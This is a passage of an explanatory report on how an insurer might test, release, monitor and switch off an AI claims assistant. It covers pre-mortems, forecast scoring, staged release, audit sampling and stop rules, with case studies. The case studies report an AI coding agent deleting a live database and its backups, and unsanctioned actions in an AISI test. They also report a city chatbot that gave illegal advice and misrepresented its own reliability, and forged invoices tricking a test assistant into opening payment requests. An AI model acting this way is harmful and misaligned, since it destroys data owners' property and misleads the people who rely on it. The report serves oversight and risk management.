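In a pre-mortem, an exercise developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. At the insurer, the chair might announce that it is a year from now and the company has withdrawn the assistant in disgrace. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons on their own, then they take turns reading them out. Because the exercise assumes failure, an adjuster with doubts can voice them without seeming to oppose the boss's project.

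Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the pre-mortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group did a pre-mortem. The others critiqued the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, or used no technique. The pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did.

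This is direct evidence about confidence, but lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. The experiment didn't establish whose estimate of the plan's chances was most accurate. The participants' careers and budgets also didn't depend on the plan, so the effect on a real project team could be smaller, or larger if the team has more doubts to suppress.

A pre-mortem can easily end as a list that nobody uses. People may also stick to safe explanations, such as too little training, and leave out awkward ones, such as the managing director's deadline. The insurer should turn each serious cause into a test, a limit on the assistant, or a risk that a named manager accepts. For example, if someone writes that a storm brought ten times the usual claims and adjusters approved everything, the team can rehearse handling that many claims.

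### The record of similar projects

People planning a project tend to build their forecast from its details and ignore how similar projects turned out. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted about 34 days and took about 56. In another of their experiments, thinking about past assignments reduced students' optimism only when they had to work out how that experience applied to the current task.

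The insurer could ask other insurers, its vendor's earlier customers and its own IT department how often comparable launches caused trouble, then start from that rate and adjust. VentureBeat's 61 percent is a share of companies rather than of launches. If the typical company had launched five equally risky features that year, the rate per feature would be about 17 percent (1 − 0.39^(1/5)). A team that puts its own risk at 2 percent would then need a specific reason for the lower figure, such as not letting the assistant open payment requests.

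The weak point is choosing which past projects to compare with. An enthusiast can pick three successful chatbots, a sceptic can pick failures from the newspapers, and vendors will recommend their happiest customers. AI also changes so quickly that a two-year-old project may be a poor guide to a current model's errors, though it may still be a fair guide to late integration work or adjusters who stop checking. It seems best to agree on the list of projects before anyone looks up how they went.

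### An appointed critic

Another option is to appoint someone to argue against release. This guarantees that the meeting hears objections, and the critic can say that they're only doing their job. But everyone else can dismiss the objections for the same reason.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which someone played devil's advocate with groups in which someone really disagreed. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions. The experiment concerned the quality of people's ideas, not their confidence in an AI system, but it gives the insurer a reason to look for someone who has real doubts, such as the fraud investigator who thinks document uploads are a mistake.

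The critic needs the test results a week before the meeting, and time to run a few cases. A critic who first sees the slides in the meeting can raise only general worries about AI, which the project team will have answered many times before.

### Written forecasts

Decision-makers can also write down the probability of each outcome they expect and have someone score these forecasts later. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the head of claims makes ten predictions at 90 percent and six come true. The score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.33. A colleague who had said 60 percent each time would have scored 0.24.

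The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that a short training in probability and working in teams each made forecasters more accurate and better calibrated. The training included comparison with similar past events, so the result also supports that practice. But the tournament scored everyone's forecasts, so it doesn't show how much scoring itself contributes. Forecasters also answered many questions with clear outcomes, whereas an insurer may launch only two AI systems a year.

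The insurer can get more practice by making several small forecasts about a launch, such as the number of complaints in the first month or the share of drafts that adjusters correct. Someone has to measure the outcomes, and not every organisation can. *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* (Recamara) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 US business leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, which found that many teams couldn't measure what their AI achieved.

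Scores can distort forecasts if they affect people's pay. A project leader who wants to look good can promise very little, or can make the prediction come true by discouraging complaints. It is safer to use the scores to decide whose estimates to trust more next time, and to have someone other than the project leader count the results.

### Release in stages

Expanding in steps limits the damage from a wrong decision. If the assistant makes a serious error in one conversation per thousand, releasing it to a tenth of customers would cause about two such errors a month instead of 20. Adjusters with 300 hours a month for review would also have nine minutes per conversation instead of 54 seconds.

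However, a small stage can miss serious errors. At that error rate, adjusters who catch 65 percent of serious errors have a 27 percent chance of reporting none in 2,000 conversations. Some errors also take far longer than a month to surface. For example, a customer who wrongly believes that the policy covers floods may not find out until after a flood.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, studies a mathematical version of this practice. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a trusted existing process:

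decision = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × existing recommendation

The weight *α* runs from 0 to 1 and changes with evidence of the AI's reliability. The AI's stated confidence alone can't raise it. In simulations where the AI was fragile, improving or good, this policy scored higher than five simpler ones, including one modelled on the old bank rules. But when the AI was consistently poor, a simpler policy that quickly fell back on the existing process did better.

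The only evidence comes from simulations and a replay of past market data, and Dixon chose the objective that defines a high score. The formula also suits investments, which a firm can split, better than a claim, which is either covered or not. The insurer could still use *α* as the share of conversations it sends to the assistant. Before each increase, it should write down which results would justify raising the share and which would call for lowering it. Otherwise the share is likely to go up every month just because the increase was planned.

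### Whether gates cost too much

These practices take time, and companies complain about it. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports a survey in which 96 percent of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. In Zapier's *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report*, 93 percent of leaders said such constraints at least occasionally kept projects from reaching production. Both companies behind these figures can profit from the idea that manual review is too slow, since OneTrust, the source of the first survey, sells governance software and Zapier sells automation. Neither figure separates good projects from bad ones, so a review that stopped a dangerous system would count as a delay in both.

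Still, the complaint has substance. Davis Polk's *Visual memo* notes that examiners long treated the 2011 bank guidance as if it were law, although many people considered it too prescriptive and unclear in key areas. Rules applied that way can lead organisations to write documents mainly to satisfy examiners. Refusing a good system also harms the people it would have helped. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the new bank guidance recognises the risk of not using models as well as the risk of using bad ones. Hospitals that tested more thoroughly were also slower to adopt generative AI.

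The insurer can estimate the harm from delay using its earlier monthly error counts: 1,000 for staff alone, 970 for the assistant alone, and 620 if staff keep the questions about gradual water damage. If a one-month review revealed the assistant's weakness on those questions, the insurer would have 7,820 wrong answers over a year, compared with 11,640 without the review. If the insurer already knew to keep those questions with staff, the month's delay would cause 380 extra wrong answers and achieve nothing. Based on these figures, the review is worthwhile if it has more than about a 9 percent chance of finding the problem.

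That calculation assumes that nobody would notice the problem for a year after release. If the insurer would have spotted and fixed it within two months, the review would need about a 54 percent chance of finding it. A long review before release is therefore much easier to justify for errors that the insurer would notice slowly or couldn't undo, such as a leaked address, than for a clumsy greeting.

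Regulators answer the objection the same way. The Federal Reserve tells banks to match the rigour of their oversight to a model's purpose and how much depends on it. A bank may do little more than list and monitor a model it considers immaterial. Similarly, the insurer could let the vendor correct office opening hours after an automated test that takes minutes (the median run of Maiorano's gate took about seven), but require independent validation before the assistant can open payment requests.

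If higher-stakes systems get more scrutiny, project teams have a reason to describe their own as low-stakes, and federal agencies have already relabelled some of theirs. Someone outside the project should set the level of scrutiny. The insurer should also require a new assessment whenever the assistant gains a new power, such as access to bank details.

### Ranking the practices, and the insurer's decision

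This ranking concerns the evidence that each practice lowers overconfidence or changes decisions. The order of the bottom four is debatable.

| Rank | Practice | Best evidence | Where it was shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Written, scored forecasts | Training and teamwork improved accuracy in a large tournament; the effect of scoring alone is unclear | Outside AI |
| 2 | Record of similar projects | Less optimistic predictions in experiments with students; also part of the tournament training | Outside AI |
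| 3 | Pre-mortem | Lower confidence in one randomised experiment | Outside AI |
| 4 | Independent validation | Executives told EY that reviews found problems and changed decisions | In AI, by self-report; long practice in banks |
| 5 | Release gate | Two of 38 versions rejected; OpenAI shelved a model | In AI, without a comparison group |
| 6 | Appointed critic | Experiments in which a real dissenter worked better | Outside AI |
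| 7 | Release in stages | Simulations | In AI, but not in a real organisation |

The top three practices require few resources, but nobody has shown that they work on a committee deciding whether to release an AI system. The insurer would be relying on evidence from flu plans, student deadlines and world politics. Gates and staged release rank low because few people have studied their effect on decisions, yet they offer the most dependable protection. A gate that managers obey will stop a failing assistant however confident they are, and a release to a tenth of customers exposes only that tenth. So it makes sense to use the top three practices to prepare for the meeting, then base the release decision on a gate.

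Suppose the final test finds five wrong answers in 600, no false promises of cover, and two forged invoices out of 300 that led the assistant to open a payment request. The wrong-answer result passes, but the invoice result fails because the pass mark allowed no such requests. The head of claims replies that an adjuster would have caught both forgeries. An internal auditor, serving as the independent validator, points out that adjusters caught only 65 percent of the planted errors, so the chance of catching both would be about 42 percent. The payment feature stays off until the vendor has fixed it and testers have attacked it again.

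A sample of 600 is also too small to rule out an unacceptable number of false promises, so staff should keep answering questions about flooding, as well as those about gradual water damage. The remaining option is a limited release, in which the assistant answers other questions for a tenth of customers and can't request payments.

Before the assistant starts, the head of claims and the auditor each write down the chance that fewer than 2 percent of its answers in the first month will be wrong. If one writes 95 percent and the other 60 percent, they should find out why they disagree before any customer uses it.

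## Monitoring after release and reversing the decision

The evidence for releasing an assistant starts to go out of date on the first day. The vendor changes the model, the insurer rewrites its policies, and fraudsters learn which documents get through. The insurer therefore has to keep measuring the assistant's performance and decide in advance which results would make it switch the assistant off.

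### What to keep checking

Complaints are the easiest information to collect, but they cover only the errors that customers notice, and customers rarely notice a false promise of flood cover. Adjusters will notice errors in the claims they handle, but not in conversations that never led to a claim. To estimate how often the assistant is wrong, the insurer has to audit a random sample of conversations.

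The insurer also needs a log of every serious error, however it came to light, and of near misses, which are errors that someone caught before they did harm. Suppose the assistant tells a customer to throw away a wet carpet before anyone has photographed it, and an adjuster phones in time to stop her. The insurer learns as much from this as it would from a disputed claim. Each entry should include the conversation, the system version, how someone found the error, and what the insurer changed.

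Comparing the audits with the log gives a rough idea of how many errors customers don't report. If a year of random audits finds ten serious errors and customers had complained about only one of them, customers are probably reporting about a tenth of all serious errors.

### How many conversations to audit

If 0.5 percent of conversations contain a serious error, a monthly audit of 300 randomly chosen conversations has about a 22 percent chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of including none of them. At full volume, about 100 customers would have had such a conversation that month.

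How often adjusters do the audit matters as much as how many conversations they read. This table assumes 20,000 conversations a month, an error rate of 0.5 percent, and reviewers who recognise every serious error.

| Audited per month | When adjusters mark them | Average number of serious errors before the audit finds one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | All at the end of the month | 129 |
| 300 | 75 at the end of each week | 80 |
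| 300 | 10 at the end of each day | 68 |
| 1,000 | All at the end of the month | 101 |
| 1,000 | 250 at the end of each week | 35 |

Marking ten conversations a day limits the harm better than marking 1,000 at the end of the month, and takes less than a third of the work.

No schedule can do much better than 68 with only 300 audits. They cover 1.5 percent of conversations, so an average of 1/0.015, or about 67, serious errors will happen by the time one is audited. This average doesn't depend on the error rate, because audits catch a worse assistant sooner, but it also harms more people each day. To bring the average down to ten, the insurer would have to audit a tenth of all conversations. While only a tenth of customers have the assistant, 300 audits cover 15 percent of its 2,000 conversations, and the average is about seven.

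If reviewers catch only 65 percent of serious errors, the figure rises from 67 to 103. Each week that conversations wait for a reviewer adds about 25 more.

An automated judge can check every conversation. Suppose it flags 70 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones, like the judge in the earlier example. If 2 percent of answers are wrong, it will flag about 1,260 conversations a month, which one adjuster could read in 63 hours. That adjuster would see far more of the serious errors than a 1.5 percent sample contains, and would see them sooner. The insurer still has to continue the random audit to discover any kind of error that the judge always misses.

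### When to switch the assistant off

One serious error in a sample of 300 leaves the true rate very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 12 to 370 serious errors a month at full volume. Suppose the insurer can accept 20 a month, or 0.1 percent. If it switched the assistant off after any serious error in the monthly sample, it would stop an assistant with exactly that rate about one month in four. If it waited for two errors, it would let an assistant with a rate of 0.5 percent keep running in more than half of months.

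A two-step rule works better. After the first serious error, staff take over that topic and adjusters mark 1,000 more random conversations. If three or more contain a serious error, the insurer switches the assistant off. The second step would stop an assistant with a serious error rate of 0.5 percent about 88 percent of the time, and one with an acceptable rate about 8 percent of the time. The marking takes two adjusters 100 hours in total, so someone has to plan for that time.

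Some failures are bad enough that nobody should wait for a larger sample. The insurer's stop rules might look like this.

| What happens | What the insurer does | Who decides | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer sees another customer's details | Switches the assistant off | Duty manager | 30 minutes |
| The daily audit finds a serious error | Gives that topic to staff and starts the larger audit | Head of claims | Same day |
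| The larger audit finds three or more | Switches the assistant off until it passes the release test again | Head of claims | Same day |
| The vendor changes the system without notice | Returns to the previous version or to staff | Head of IT | Same day |

The duty manager needs the authority and the login to do this at night without asking anyone. In a European poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security workers, 59 percent of respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. Only 21 percent said it could do so within half an hour. At full volume the insurer's assistant has about 28 conversations an hour, so if halting it takes 30 minutes, about 14 more customers are exposed to the fault. If the fault appears on Friday evening and nobody acts for 60 hours, nearly 1,700 are exposed.

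Staff also have to be able to take the work back. If the insurer has already laid off its adjusters, the manager can't switch off the assistant without leaving customers with nobody to talk to.

### Retesting after a change

The insurer's own changes can break the assistant as easily as the vendor's. Suppose the insurer raises the amount customers pay towards a burst-pipe claim from $250 to $500. If nobody updates the assistant's documents, it will keep quoting $250. If nobody updates the test's reference answers either, the test will mark $250 as correct and the error will go undetected.

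The size of the retest should depend on the change. A new model needs the full release test on fresh cases, along with the collection of past attacks. When policy wording changes, the insurer can run every case that depends on the changed clause, plus a random sample of the others in case the new text causes errors in other answers.

Vendors don't always announce changes, so the insurer could also send the assistant the same 50 questions every night from an ordinary customer account. If an update breaks 5 percent of answers to questions like these, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of the 50 goes wrong. If it breaks 2 percent, the chance is 64 percent. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so the insurer should first repeat the questions for a couple of weeks and keep those that the assistant answers consistently. The test can alert the insurer to a problem but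 doesn't measure the assistant's accuracy, because questions that a system answers reliably are easier than average.

### How many organisations are ready

Surveys of readiness give very different results, depending on how much they require. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) covers 950 US business leaders, 100 of them in insurance. Mascellino's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (2026) describes a separate ISACA survey on cybersecurity. Corporate Compliance Insights' *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* (2026) includes a survey by Schellman, a compliance firm, of 525 US specialists in AI governance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports a survey by EY.

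| Source | What the organisation has | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant Thornton | A tested response plan for AI failures | 20% |
| Mascellino | At least one AI incident exercise | At most 29% |
| Corporate Compliance Insights | Documented procedures for AI incidents | 44% |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Escalation procedures for AI agents that behave unexpectedly | About 80% |

The samples differ, but the lower figures are for organisations that have tested their response, and the higher ones are for those that have procedures. An untested procedure can fail for simple reasons, such as the only person with the password being on holiday. It may also cover the wrong events. Recamara reports that many companies have incident playbooks but haven't adapted them to problems such as hallucination or model drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. Meanwhile, nearly three in four of Grant Thornton's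 respondents were giving AI agents access to their data and processes, although that figure includes pilots.

*Human by Design* (2026) summarises research by BSI, the British standards body, in which 75 percent of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year and 38 percent had an AI governance programme, up from 24 percent in the 2025 poll described in Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, adds that 47 percent had a formal process for managing AI incidents. That figure needs checking, because BSI's 2025 poll had the same percentage for a different question about whether businesses control AI through formal processes.

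AI incidents often reach senior leaders without leading to a change in policy. In a survey IBM commissioned of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Middle East, 80 percent had seen an AI incident reach the board or senior leaders within a year (IBM, *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite*, 2026). Of those organisations, 40 percent changed their governance policy in response (Nordqvist, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, 2026). An incident that reaches the board is partly a sign that reporting works, and it may not require a policy change. If a document reader is faulty, for example, repairing it may be enough.

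There is little direct evidence that checking declines after release. The hospital survey comes closest, because fewer hospitals monitored most of their predictive models after launch than checked most of them for accuracy. But it didn't follow the same models over time, so the gap could come from hospitals that never intended to monitor. Other surveys differ widely. In Schellman's, 27 percent called their AI governance mature, operational and continuously monitored, while 81 percent of EY's respondents claimed continuous monitoring. A company with a dashboard that nobody acted on could fairly claim continuous monitoring without meeting Schellman's description.

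Even good monitoring may not change a decision. IT Brief UK describes a survey on AI and other transformation projects in which 24 percent of UK respondents said their organisations ignored or dismissed evidence of failure. In the same survey, 23 percent said staff kept quiet about programmes they thought were failing. Stop rules help because an auditor can point to a limit the head of claims has already signed.

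### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot was answering incoming calls (Information Age, *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts*). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (Bloomberg, *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*). The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the workplace tribunal.

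On 21 August the bank reversed the job cuts. In a statement quoted in the Cootamundra Herald's *Commonwealth Bank reverses AI chatbot job cuts*, it conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles weren't redundant. It apologised and let the staff choose between staying in their roles, moving within the bank and leaving. The Finance Sector Union, which called this a win, had a clear interest in the dispute, but the bank's admission supports the union's main point.

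Both sides' numbers could be right. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have 1,000 more to answer. Before cutting jobs, the bank should have spent several months tracking how many calls reached its staff, how long callers waited and how much overtime staff worked. An insurer would need a full year, because an assistant that seems to replace ten adjusters in June may not do so when pipes freeze in January.

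### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 journalists found that, according to its answers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal, the second with rare exceptions. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot couldn't give the correct minimum wage.

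The city already knew the chatbot could be wrong, because the chatbot's web page carried a warning. At a panel that month, the small business commissioner mentioned a lawsuit over a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), which quotes him, also quotes a contractor who said "How do we get to yes?" was the question in every conversation with the commissioner's team.

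An ordinary product-level evaluation would very probably have caught these faults. City lawyers could have written 100 common questions with correct answers in a few days, and whether a boss can keep the tips would surely have been among them. The journalists chose their own questions, so their findings don't give an error rate, but a city service that recommends breaking the law on such basic points would fail any reasonable test.

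The city kept the chatbot running, improved some answers and added a stronger warning not to use the replies as legal or professional advice. When a journalist then asked the chatbot whether its answers were suitable for professional business advice, it replied that they were. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to questions about government services in general. Nine months later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it was still in beta testing and still not consistently accurate. The agency responsible disagreed with all seven recommendations.

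A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the service, which he called "functionally unusable" and said cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, some 22 months after the first report. A member of his transition team had seen the journalists' work and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The city ended the service only after an election and a budget gap, though a stop rule could have ended it in a week. A rule requiring a new test before each extension would at least have prevented the city from adding subjects while the chatbot was still giving wrong answers on the first one.

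### The database that disappeared in nine seconds

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. According to Mills, the agent used a credential error and an access token that nobody had checked, and no step required a person's approval. Mills's account warrants some caution because it is secondhand and Mills wrongly counts the deletion among the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test. Mills doesn't report what the company had tested beforehand or whether it recovered its data.

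Monitoring couldn't have prevented this deletion, which took nine seconds. An organisation that can halt its AI within half an hour is among the best prepared in ISACA's poll, but that would still have been too slow. It is more useful for testers to list, before release, everything the agent's account can do, so that an engineer can remove its permission to delete live data. Backups should require separate credentials that the agent never has. The insurer can test both safeguards on a copy of the claims system by logging in with the assistant's credentials and trying to delete a file, then restoring the copy from a backup.

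### What case reports leave out

These cases became public because somebody had a reason to publicise them. The bank's staff had a union, and any journalist could try New York's chatbot. Few people outside government would have heard of the systems that Veterans Affairs withdrew if the department hadn't had to publish an inventory. News coverage tends to miss assistants that work well for years, as well as those that mislead a few customers a month who never find out.

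A rough comparison suggests that many AI failures go unreported. Mills writes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, a rate of about 700 a year. BSI polled 1,287 business leaders, and if all of them answered the question about failures, about 965 of their organisations had at least one in a year. So a single poll may have covered more failures than the database collects worldwide in a year. Many of BSI's failures were probably too minor for a public database, but that is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

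The insurer can use published cases to decide what to rehearse, such as a weekend shutdown or a deleted claims file. It can use its own audits to estimate how often its assistant will fail, because it knows how many conversations it checked. Published cases don't allow such an estimate because nobody knows how many similar systems are running without trouble.
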